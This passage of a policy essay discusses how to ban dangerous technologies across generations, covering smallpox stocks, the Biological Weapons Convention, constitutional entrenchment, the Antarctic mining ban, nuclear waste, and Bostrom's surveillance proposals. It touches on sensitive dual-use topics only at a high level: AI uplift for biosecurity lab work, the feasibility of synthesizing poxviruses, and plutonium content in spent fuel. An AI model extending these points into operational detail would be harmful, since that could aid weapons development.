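Chan and colleagues reviewed the research up to September 2026 and concluded that AI helps much more with computer work than with physical work. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also cite critics who think that researchers have exaggerated the skill barrier and that current models can guide a user accurately through difficult laboratory work.

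Machines can also take over some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI directs a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Someone with such a robot would need less skill but more equipment. Guarding equipment would therefore matter more, and a ban that relied on skills dying out would be less secure than it looked in 1995.

Nuclear design is probably better protected from this than biology. Much of what the retired designers knew came from secret tests, so an AI system could learn it only if somebody had recorded it and given the system access to the records. But governments that keep such records for safety reasons, or build them into simulation programs, also preserve some of the knowledge that people would have to lose for the weapons to be uninvented.

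### Smallpox after eradication

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A worldwide vaccination campaign eliminated it, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Since then nobody has been able to get the virus from a patient. The only known stocks are in two laboratories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. Few dangerous materials should be easier to put out of reach permanently, but governments have failed for decades to agree to destroy these stocks.

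According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, decided in 1996 and 1999 that the stocks of smallpox virus should be destroyed. It reaffirmed this in 2011 but said members still had to agree on a date once crucial research was finished. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, notes that a review commissioned by WHO concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. Scientists already had the virus's full genetic sequence, and manufacturers can make smallpox vaccine without the virus.

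Those who want to keep the virus reply that research on it has been useful. In 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. That year, most members of WHO's advisory committee thought live virus was still needed to develop more drugs. Most also thought that, beyond the studies already approved, it was not needed to develop safer vaccines. Some of the research has also helped doctors deal with mpox, a related disease that people still catch.

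It is also hard to be sure that the two official stocks are the only ones. In 2014 staff at an American government facility in Maryland found sixteen old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. One held a strain scientists had not seen before. WHO had inspected the official stocks for years, but its inspectors could not have checked vials that everyone had forgotten. The discovery is a reason to keep vaccines and drugs ready, whatever happens to the official stocks.

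In early 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. *Horsepox* (Coyne 2018) explains that they hoped to develop better vaccines, but that the article caused an intense debate because others might use similar methods to make smallpox. Destroying the smallpox stocks would still prevent a theft or accident at the two laboratories that hold them, but it would no longer put the virus out of reach, because a capable team could try to make it again.

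Before the horsepox work appeared, some scientists had already cited synthetic biology as a reason to keep the smallpox virus. The Scientist reports that Inger Damon of the CDC and two co-authors thought it made final destruction "problematic" and further vaccine research necessary. The CDC has an interest in the answer because it holds one of the two stocks, but the argument still deserves a reply. If enemies can recreate the virus, defenders lose something by destroying their own samples. But if researchers can recreate it too, destroying the samples is less final than it once was, which weakens the argument for keeping them as a precaution.

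Governments have tried to replace the physical barrier with rules. WHO forbids attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and it bars all laboratories except the two official ones from holding more than a fifth of the virus's genome. A 2004 American law punishes unauthorized production of the virus with 25 years to life in prison. Epstein and colleagues note that the law defined smallpox so broadly that it arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine, so the ban may have restricted the defence against smallpox as well as smallpox itself. A federal advisory board recommended repealing the law in 2006.

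WHO's position has since moved away from destruction. The committee that oversees this work has advised by consensus that the virus should be kept, according to WHO's page *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review the question in 2029, or sooner if needed. After its latest inspection of the American laboratory, in April and May 2026, WHO (2026) reported nothing that required immediate correction.

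### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. More than 180 states now belong to it. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The wording sensibly leaves room for vaccines and medical research, but it also means that a facility holding many dangerous germs may be legal.

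The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, ratified it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that included VECTOR. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme to Western governments, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

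The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to inspect a suspicious site. A member could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members later negotiated over a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Inspections would have made it riskier to run an enormous illegal programme, but they would not have solved everything, because legitimate vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers.

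The treaty still gave some protection. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty made it harder for a later president to restart it openly. Most members have probably never wanted such weapons, and the treaty gives those that might want them a reason to fear exposure. But it could not keep the weapons out of reach of a powerful state that was willing to lie, and those who obeyed it were still in danger from that state.

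### How often restraint has succeeded

Famous cases such as smallpox and the Soviet programme may give too gloomy a picture. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and technology, gives a long list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Governments considered or began about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

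Some of the delays had little to do with danger. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were too expensive as well as too risky. These cases show that people don't have to build everything they can, but they provide little evidence about whether a ban would hold when a technology is cheap, useful, and widely wanted.

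Maas thinks we undercount restraint. New weapons and broken treaties are easier to remember than weapons nobody built, which get little mention in the historical record, if any. People also tend to explain restraint away. When a government gives up on a technology because it fears the risks, historians may assume that the technology would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have gone ahead.

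This is a fair point, but failures of restraint can also go unrecorded. For years hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew how large its biological weapons programme was, so a survey made in 1980 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. We also cannot count every technology that people might have built, so there is no clear total to compare the listed cases with. Maas's survey refutes the claim that restraint never works, but we cannot use it to estimate how often restraint works.

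For some technologies, even a high rate of restraint would not be enough. Suppose that 38 states could each build a weapon that would destroy civilization, and that each is 99 per cent likely to refrain, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would build it is still about 32 per cent. In practice states do not decide independently, since a state that refrains may reassure the others, while one that builds the weapon may frighten its neighbours into doing the same. A ban that gets most states to refrain may therefore be fairly stable until one state breaks it.

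According to Maas, states and companies have found it easier to hold back when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for advanced AI, which brings in money at each stage and has many developers. It is useful to look for these conditions before relying on any ban.

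### Giving a technology up or changing the order of arrival

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, about the dangers of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. He did not think people could build adequate shields against them. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning a decision not to develop technologies that are too dangerous. He was also willing to limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

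Joy wanted to give up particular technologies, so his proposal need not lead to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom fears. But relinquishment has to last as long as the technology remains dangerous, and everyone capable of building it has to take part. The technology also tends to become easier to build over time, as equipment gets cheaper and people learn related skills for other purposes.

Differential technological development, which Bostrom prefers, requires less, because the defence only has to be ready before the danger arrives. Suppose terrorists will be able to make a certain germ in twenty years, a vaccine will be ready in thirty, and the risk of an attack is 2 per cent in each year between. The chance of an attack before the vaccine is ready is then about 18 per cent. If an imperfect ban delays the germ by six years and extra funding brings the vaccine forward by three, the gap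 shrinks to one year and the chance falls to 2 per cent.

A ban that cannot last for ever may therefore still protect people, provided it lasts until a defence is ready and somebody is working on that defence. Smallpox is a fairly good example. WHO estimated in 2019 that stockpiles around the world held 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine, and doctors now have drugs as well. A recreated virus could still kill a great many people, but they would be better protected than they would have been without those preparations.

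Researchers cannot always tell which technologies are protective. Noyce, Lederman and Evans were trying to improve a vaccine when they made horsepox, but their work also showed that smallpox could probably be made too. A government that funded such research as a defence might make the danger arrive sooner. It would do better to fund measures that help against many diseases and are of little use to an attacker, such as better ventilation, protective masks and systems for spotting outbreaks early.

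Developing the defence first also fails if no adequate defence is possible, or if it would take longer than any delay could last. Mirror bacteria may be an example, if immune systems could not recognize them. People would then have to rely on relinquishment, as Joy proposed, and even a small breach of the ban could be fatal. Relinquishment is most necessary where a ban has to work perfectly, so it is best to begin before anyone has shown that the technology works, while few people have the skills and hardly anyone depends on it for a living.

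## How hard a ban should be to lift

A ban on a dangerous technology works best if it begins before anyone depends on the technology, but at that stage its drafters know very little about what they are forbidding. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy writer David Collingridge, describes this dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course easily, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know whether to. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A government that acted on this view would have tarred the roads, which would probably have led to more cars.

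Collingridge advised people who have to decide in ignorance to prefer decisions they can correct, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A decision is correctable in his sense if a mistake would come to light quickly and be easy to undo. Releasing a self-spreading germ is not, because nobody could undo it. An ordinary legal ban is easy to undo, but mistakes in it are hard to notice. Everyone may find out if a government wrongly permits a plague weapon, but if it wrongly forbids research that would have led to a cure, the people who die without the cure will never know. A ban is therefore correctable only if somebody keeps checking whether it is a mistake.

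Drafters can choose among six main designs, listed here from the easiest to lift to the hardest.

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | What later people must do to lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with an end date | The ban ends | Nothing |
| Ban with review dates | The ban continues | Pass an ordinary repeal, which each review obliges them to consider |
| Ban with a reopening condition | The ban continues | Show that the technology meets the condition, then vote |
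| Constitutional entrenchment | The ban continues | Win a large majority, a referendum or several votes |
| Unamendable clause | The ban continues | Break with the constitution |
| Physical destruction | The technology stays out of reach | Rebuild it |

Drafters can also combine these designs, for example by entrenching a ban that has a review date.

### Bans that expire

The best-known argument for laws that expire is in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789. Jefferson thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no power over it after death. To find out how long a generation's authority lasts, he used a French table of deaths to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He wrote that enforcing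 a law for longer was "an act of force and not of right". In a population where everyone lives to 80 and votes from 18, the same method gives 31 years.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that later people could repeal a law they disliked. He answered that the power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies, and bribery corrupts them, so bad laws survive. This is a strong argument against a ban that continues by default. But the same factions can also prevent a renewal. If a ban expires every nineteen years, a company that wants the technology can end the ban by delaying the vote past the expiry date, without persuading anyone that the technology is safe. If deadlock stopped one renewal in ten, whatever the merits, a ban would have a 41 per cent chance of lapsing at least once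 in five renewals.

Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790 (*James Madison to Jefferson*) with practical objections, which Tremmel (2019) quotes in *Whose constitution?*. He warned that if a constitution lapsed before people had agreed on a new one, the country might have no government for a time, and that each renewal would stir up factions that might not otherwise exist. He preferred to treat people's failure to repeal a law as tacit assent to it. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he also argued that the living owe a debt to the dead for the improvements they inherit.

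Madison's worry about gaps matters more for a ban on a catastrophic technology than for a constitution, since a few months without the ban might be enough for someone to release a plague. His other two arguments are weaker. The argument from tacit assent has the same weakness as Beckman's, since opponents of a law may lack the votes to repeal it. The argument from debt has some merit, because people can owe their lives to an old ban. But a debt is limited, and it is hard to see how gratitude could oblige people to keep a ban after the danger has passed.

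A moratorium is the right choice when researchers expect to answer a specific question by a set date, and when an accidental lapse would do little harm. It fails if the research is late or if everyone has stopped paying attention by the end date. Drafters can reduce the second risk by having the ban renew automatically for a year whenever a legislature has not voted.

### Reviews at fixed intervals

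Tremmel wants a constitution to continue by default, with a reform commission examining it every 25 years. He rejects both constitutions that expire and constitutions that nobody can change. Each commission would sit for no more than a year and propose changes to single clauses, and the citizens would vote on them. Tremmel would not count it as a failure if some commissions proposed very little, or if the voters rejected their proposals, because each generation would still have had its say.

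American states show why reviews should be automatic. Fourteen states regularly ask their voters whether to call a convention on the state constitution. According to figures Tremmel cites, states had held 72 such votes by 1970, and voters had said yes in 29. Only 21 conventions followed, because the sitting government or legislature resisted the other eight. A ban's opponents might similarly wait a long time for a review if they had to rely on a hostile government to organize it.

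An automatic review gives opponents of a ban an occasion to make their case, as Jefferson wanted, but without the risk under his scheme that the ban lapses by accident. Tremmel thinks that every five years would be too often for a constitution. For a technology, the interval should depend on how fast people are learning about it. Twenty-five years is a very long time in virology, and a patient who needs a forbidden treatment may not live to see the next review. A ban could let a national academy of sciences call an early review. But each review is another opportunity to lift the ban wrongly, and manufacturers can hire lobbyists for every one.

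Tremmel cites a study of constitutions since 1789, by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, which found that flexible constitutions tended to last longer, perhaps because discontented people could amend them instead of overthrowing them. Advocates of rigid bans tend to assume the opposite, that a ban lasts longer if it is harder to change. The study also estimated that the least inclusive constitutions, those that left out important political groups, would last 14 years and the most inclusive 69. These are only correlations, and peaceful countries may simply find it easier to write flexible and inclusive constitutions. A ban can also survive in name while its exceptions multiply. Still, the finding about flexibility is a reason to let later people amend a ban's details, so that they don't have to abolish the whole ban to remove one bad clause.

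### Tests for reopening

A ban can include a review date, when later people reconsider it, and a reopening condition, which they must show has been met before they lift it. For an engineered germ, the condition might be a vaccine that protects 95 per cent of those who receive it, with enough doses for everyone. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

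If drafters publish the condition for lifting a ban, researchers know what they would have to achieve, politicians cannot lift the ban just because it has become unpopular, and supporters cannot invent a new reason for it whenever somebody answers the old one. But drafters may choose the wrong test. For example, a vaccine that works against every known strain may not work against a strain that somebody makes after the ban is lifted. Drafters may also demand evidence that people could get only by building the forbidden technology, which would make the ban permanent even if nobody intended that.

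Somebody also has to judge whether a technology has met the condition. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, compares rules that bind elected politicians with independent bodies that decide in their place. An independent body can respond to new evidence more easily than politicians bound by a fixed rule can, and its members don't have to worry about the next election. But he points out that independence doesn't guarantee good motives, and that we can't infer experts' goals from their expertise. A panel of virologists, for example, might include people who would like to do the forbidden research.

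González-Ricoy holds that such bodies are legitimate only if nobody has more power than their contemporaries to decide about the future, and those who decide are authorized by the relevant public and accountable to it. Unborn people cannot authorize anyone, but he suggests that an institution can partly make up for this by protecting their interests well, as a doctor may treat an unconscious patient who cannot consent. The public then relies heavily on the body's good judgement. A narrow mandate and close supervision by parliament would help, but he admits they would also reduce the flexibility and independence that made the body attractive.

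Independent bodies are also easy to abolish. Israel had a commissioner for future generations for only one term, and Hungary downgraded a similar office in 2012. González-Ricoy cites survey experiments in which binding rules made people more willing to support long-term investments, while handing decisions to independent bodies had no observable effect. A sensible compromise would be to have a panel report publicly on whether the condition has been met, and to let elected politicians vote on lifting the ban only if the panel says it has. Politicians could not then lift the ban out of impatience alone. The panel would still make mistakes, but politicians could reject a mistaken approval.

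### Entrenched bans

Lifting an entrenched ban requires more than an ordinary vote, such as a larger majority or a referendum. *Constitutions and Future Generations* notes that in some countries, one parliament must declare a constitutional clause open to revision before an election, and only the next parliament may change it. Opponents of a ban protected in this way would have to persuade two successive parliaments.

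Gosseries (2014), in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, argues that concern for later generations can sometimes justify making rules hard to change, despite the problems this causes. He distinguishes rigidity within a generation from rigidity between generations. If people who pass a ban make it hard for themselves to lift, only they have a complaint, and they agreed to it. Restricting later generations, who had no say, is harder to justify. It is easiest to justify if those restricted would gain from lifting the ban while their successors suffered the damage, since a majority that will be dead before the disaster has little reason to be careful.

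Tremmel illustrates the same distinction with Ulysses, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses restricted himself, whereas a generation that entrenches a ban restricts its grandchildren. Some constitutional theorists, such as Bruce Ackerman, reply that a rule may deserve protection if people adopted it after long public deliberation and with very wide agreement, since it then restrains short-sighted politicians more than citizens. For example, a convention of citizens chosen by lot could draft a ban, which voters would then have to approve in a referendum with a minimum turnout. This would make the ban more legitimate, but later generations would still have had no part in the deliberation. They should at least be able to lift the ban by a procedure as demanding as the one that created it.

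Drafters often want a ban to be harder to lift than it was to pass. In 2011 the Spanish parliament put a limit on public debt into the constitution within weeks and without a referendum. A legislature that bans a technology that quickly should not require three-quarters of a later legislature to lift the ban. A catastrophic danger may justify a demanding procedure for lifting, because a mistaken release would be much harder to correct than a mistaken ban. But drafters who believe this should be willing to win the same majority to pass the ban.

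Defenders of very rigid rules sometimes point out that later people can always replace the whole constitution. González-Ricoy compares this to telling a man who wants to stay married that his intrusive mother-in-law is harmless because he could always divorce his wife. People should not have to give up their courts and elections to get a forbidden medicine, so it is better to entrench a ban in a separate law or treaty than in a constitution that people value for other reasons.

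Some mild entrenchment takes no power away from later people. Under the legal doctrine of precedent, a court that departs from an earlier decision has to explain why, and Gosseries (2025) thinks this leaves the present court free to decide. A law could likewise require any legislature that lifts a ban to publish an answer to each of the original reasons for it. Gosseries also suggests that stability may give people reason to follow inherited rules for changing a constitution, even though the dead have no authority over them. A country that alternately banned and permitted the same technology would repeatedly interrupt research without keeping the danger away.

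### Clauses that nobody may amend

No country has ever had a wholly unamendable constitution, according to work by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai that Tremmel cites. But 28 per cent of the 735 constitutions Roznai examined made some clause unamendable. These clauses most often protect a country's system of government. In constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30 per cent of such clauses concerned basic rights.

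The record of unamendable constitutional clauses is a reason not to trust one generation's certainty. Until 1808 the United States Constitution forbade any amendment to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. Iran's 1979 constitution makes its Islamic character unalterable, although most Iranians alive today were born after it was adopted. Some writers reply that a revolution can overthrow any constitution. Tremmel calls this the most cynical argument for rigidity because so many people die in revolutions.

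An unamendable ban would also restrict the wrong people. It would stop a cautious, law-abiding government that had found a safe way to use the technology, but not a government willing to break its own constitution to build the weapon. The ban might still do some good by making a breach more obvious and shameful. But a very demanding amendment procedure would have much the same effect, and people with good evidence that the danger had passed could still lift the ban.

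A temporary lock is easier to defend. Tremmel cites Kuwait and Greece, whose constitutions bar amendments for five years, and Qatar, whose constitution bars them for ten. Portugal also has a five-year limit, but four-fifths of its parliament can override it. A ban might reasonably have such a lock while its inspectorate is being set up, so that the first scandal or shortage does not end the ban before anyone can tell whether it works.

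Physical destruction restricts people who break the law as well as people who obey it, which no legal clause can do. It is most useful for something dangerous that is slow to rebuild and has no good use, such as a stockpile of finished warheads. It is less useful if people can rebuild the thing quickly, as they may soon be able to do with smallpox, and it does harm if they turn out to need what was destroyed.

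### Twenty chances to make a mistake

The strongest argument for making a ban hard to lift is that later people will have many chances to lift it wrongly. Suppose that a technology remains dangerous for ever and that each of twenty generations decides once whether to keep the ban. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly lifting it, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

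Even though each generation is very likely to decide correctly, the ban will probably not last through twenty generations. At thirty years each, that is six hundred years, which is short because the danger is permanent.

Now suppose that one generation must vote to lift the ban and the next must confirm it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. There are nineteen such pairs among twenty generations, so the total chance of a wrongful lifting is a little under 5 per cent, compared with about two in three when a single vote is enough.

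But independence means that the second generation is no more likely to be wrong even if the first one was, which is very hard to believe. The second generation may rely on the same flawed safety study, or on a new study by researchers whose teachers wrote the old one. Companies that expect the ban to end may already have built factories and hired staff. Whatever made the technology tempting, such as a war or an energy shortage, may not have ended. The table shows how the result changes if a generation that follows a mistaken vote is more likely to repeat the mistake.

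| Chance that the next generation confirms a mistaken vote | Chance of a wrongful lifting within twenty generations |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 100% | 62% |

A rule requiring two votes achieves almost nothing if the second is a formality. Some constitutions require votes by two legislatures with an election between them, but if everyone votes from 18 to 80, an interval of five years replaces only about 8 per cent of the electorate. Thirty years would replace nearly half. Even then, the two electorates may make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. It would help more to pay a new team to repeat the safety tests from the beginning and to give the ban's defenders enough money to look for flaws.

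A second vote also delays good decisions. Suppose that the technology becomes safe, perhaps because of a vaccine, and that each generation then has an 80 per cent chance of recognizing this. The ban will last another 1.25 generations on average if one vote can lift it, and about 2.8 if two generations in a row must agree. At thirty years to a generation, the second vote adds about 47 years, and many of the people who need the technology will die in that time.

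The calculation also assumes that people never get better at judging the danger. If the chance of a mistake started at 5 per cent and halved with each generation, the chance of a wrongful lifting over twenty generations would be only about 10 per cent, even with a single vote. Research that steadily reduces error could prevent most of the mistakes that a second vote would prevent, without adding a delay. We cannot assume that errors will halve, and they might increase if people forget why the ban exists. But a rule that makes a ban harder to lift and stops research into the danger could easily leave people less safe.

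People could restore a wrongly lifted ban in time to prevent a disaster if the first failure were visible and local. But if the first failure could release a plague, the 64 per cent figure is close to the chance of a disaster. A second vote by a later generation is worth the long delay only when the first failure could be that severe.

### The Antarctic mining ban

The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty combines several of these designs. Governments signed it in Madrid in 1991, and it took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. This ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The procedure for amending it changes that year.

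Until then, the ban can change only if all the consultative parties agree. These are the states that earn a vote on Antarctic affairs by doing substantial research there. From January 2048 any one of them can demand a conference to review the protocol. A majority of the parties at the conference must vote for an amendment, including three-quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26 of those states.

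Lifting the ban on mining also requires a binding legal regime to be in force, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining would be acceptable and on what terms. The regime must protect the interests of both the states that claim Antarctic territory and those that reject such claims. Governments therefore can't abolish the ban first and argue about the rules later. But this condition can be met without anyone showing that mining would be safe.

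Under an unusual provision of the protocol, any party may give notice that it is leaving if an amendment adopted by a conference has not taken effect within three years. Its departure takes effect two years after the notice, so the earliest a state could leave by this route is about 2053. The American government insisted on the provision in 1991 because it did not want a single country to be able to keep the ban in place for ever. Any one of the 26 states can still delay an amendment by refusing to ratify it, but the others can eventually leave the protocol.

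This is a reasonable compromise for mining. A mine does most of its damage locally and over many years, so if one country left the protocol, the others would have time to respond. The same rule would be terrible for an engineered plague, because one country that left could endanger everyone. Drafters of a ban on a catastrophic technology could copy the review conference and the condition that replacement rules must already be in force, but they should leave out the right to withdraw.

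The 26 votes also provide less protection than they seem to. The states would all be deciding at about the same time, and if the price of some metal had risen tenfold, most of them would be tempted to lift the ban, so they might easily all make the same mistake. The ban has not yet faced a serious test either, because mining under kilometres of ice in one of the remotest places on Earth would be extremely expensive. Governments have changed their minds about Antarctic minerals before. In 1988 they finished negotiating a convention that would have regulated mining, but Australia and France turned against it the next year, and by 1991 governments had agreed on a ban instead.

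### Nuclear waste that successors can recover

Engineers who design underground stores for nuclear waste face the same choice. They can make the waste retrievable or try to put it permanently out of reach. Later generations might want to retrieve it to repair a leak, use the remaining uranium and plutonium as fuel, or dispose of it in a better way. A 2006 French law requires the country's deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue the project or to reconsider earlier choices.

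But later people could also recover material for bombs. Used fuel from an ordinary reactor is about 1 per cent plutonium by weight. This plutonium is harder to make into a weapon than plutonium produced for the purpose, but it is usable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb. Finland has designed its Onkalo repository to hold 6,500 tonnes of used fuel more than 400 metres underground. That fuel would contain roughly 65 tonnes of plutonium, enough for about 8,000 bombs.

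At first, radiation protects the buried fuel from thieves, since anyone who handled it without heavy shielding would soon receive a fatal dose. Much of this radiation comes from caesium-137, half of which decays every 30 years, so only about a thousandth is left after 300 years. Plutonium-239, the form most useful in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99 per cent of it would still be there. The fuel therefore becomes easier to steal long before it becomes useless for bombs.

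This suggests keeping a repository open for the first century or so, when defects in the containers are most likely to be found and the fuel is still dangerous to handle, and then filling in the tunnels. A state could still dig up the plutonium, but it would need a chemical plant to separate it and months or years of heavy work that satellites could probably see. A thief could do none of this. Later generations with a good reason to recover the fuel could still do so, at great expense and in full view of their neighbours. However, this protection depends on somebody continuing to watch the site, which would be hard to ensure for thousands of years.

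Separating the plutonium before burial avoids part of the problem. France does this with much of its used fuel, so the waste meant for its repository contains relatively little plutonium. But the separated plutonium has to stay under guard above ground until reactors use it, and it is much easier to make into a weapon than plutonium still in used fuel.

How easily people can recover plutonium also affects whether rivals trust each other to disarm. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from their weapons programmes. The American government later decided to dilute its share and bury it, because burning it in reactors had become too expensive. President Vladimir Putin objected that the Americans could recover the diluted plutonium for weapons, and Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. The two countries had other quarrels at the time,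 but the technical objection was fair. The case for keeping weapons plutonium retrievable is weak, because nobody needs to inspect it for leaks to learn how to store it better. The case is stronger for used fuel, at least until engineers have watched the first containers long enough to know whether they hold.

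## The dangers of enforcing a ban across generations

A buried repository needs guards, and a ban on a germ needs inspectors who can enter laboratories and police who can act on what the inspectors find. If the ban lasts for centuries, so will these powers, and the people who inherit them may want to use them for something else. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against a catastrophe do humanity more harm than good. A world police force that nobody can dismiss could take away most of later generations' other options as well as the banned weapon.

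### Bostrom's case for policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks the usual measures would fail if a discovery put mass destruction within anyone's reach. Other scientists would rediscover whatever was kept secret, nobody can confiscate materials as common as glass, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Governments would need two much greater powers. The first is "preventive policing", a state's ability to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from doing something highly illegal. The second is "global governance", the ability to solve the most serious problems of cooperation between states, even when some have strong reasons to cheat or stay out of an agreement.

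If anyone can build a bomb at home, each state has to watch its own citizens, because a treaty between governments does nothing to stop a lone attacker. If two governments are each tempted to strike first, watching citizens hardly helps, and some authority above both would have to order them to disarm and inspect them afterwards. Bostrom suggests that this authority might keep nuclear weapons of its own in case one of them tried to rearm. A germ that could kill billions after a single release would require both policing and global governance, since one country that failed to watch its citizens would endanger all the rest. In his view, it would be unacceptable for a country to refuse to watch its citizens, even if its constitution protected privacy.

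Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

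Watching everyone is much easier than judging everyone correctly. Bostrom thinks that after home-made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter and that the surveillance software catches them all. In a population of eight billion, that makes 8,000 plotters, so to keep to Bostrom's ratio the software must wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. If it flags one in a thousand, eight million innocent people go to prison. Even a rate of one in 10,000, repeated every year for sixty years, would imprison about 0.6 per cent of innocent people, or 48 million, at some time in their lives.

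Bostrom concedes that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority find people with unpopular beliefs. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, there would also be no other country where people could try something better. He still thinks governments might need to build the surveillance system in advance, because construction would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days. They could keep it mostly switched off until such a discovery. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a system designed in calm times might be less oppressive than one improvised in a crisis.

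He concludes that the possibility of such a discovery is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger. He would start with narrower steps, such as tracking key materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. He defends preventive policing only against actions that nearly everybody condemns. But a tag that can recognize bomb-making can also recognize a political meeting, so this limit would hold only if whoever ran the system respected it.

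### Hanson's doubts and the Enlightenment critique

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's article in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance, saying they were already well known. Hanson answered that much stronger governance could have drawbacks nobody had noticed yet, and that scholars should look for them too. He also doubted the common claim that individuals and small groups can do great damage more and more easily with germs, bombs or computers, and said he had never seen data showing such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

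This is a good reason not to treat every amateur biologist as a threat, but it is weak evidence about Bostrom's main worry, a single discovery that breaks the pattern. Someone extrapolating from the power of explosives up to 1940 would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

Hanson's warning that "bad cases make bad law" is harder to answer. If extreme and unlikely scenarios can justify a stronger government, we also have to consider extreme and unlikely scenarios in which that government causes the disaster, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, this person has to survive about a thousand moods, and even a 50 per cent chance of that requires a monthly risk below about 0.07 per cent. Internal divisions help protect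 minds, because a suicidal part rarely wins over the rest. Having many governments protects the world in a similar way, and a single world government might lose that protection.

The analogy works for decisions that need wide support, such as giving up a whole field of medicine. It fails for a weapon that would let any one state destroy everyone, because each additional state that has the weapon is another that might turn suicidal. Hanson's point is therefore a good reason to require several independent bodies to agree before enforcers act, but not a reason to let many states keep such weapons.

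The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely. States have committed most of the mass killings that come anywhere near Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want dangerous technologies for itself, starting with nuclear weapons and the AI that ran its surveillance. Even if it had the power to solve a problem, it might not be willing to. Many governments still subsidize fossil fuels, though they could stop.

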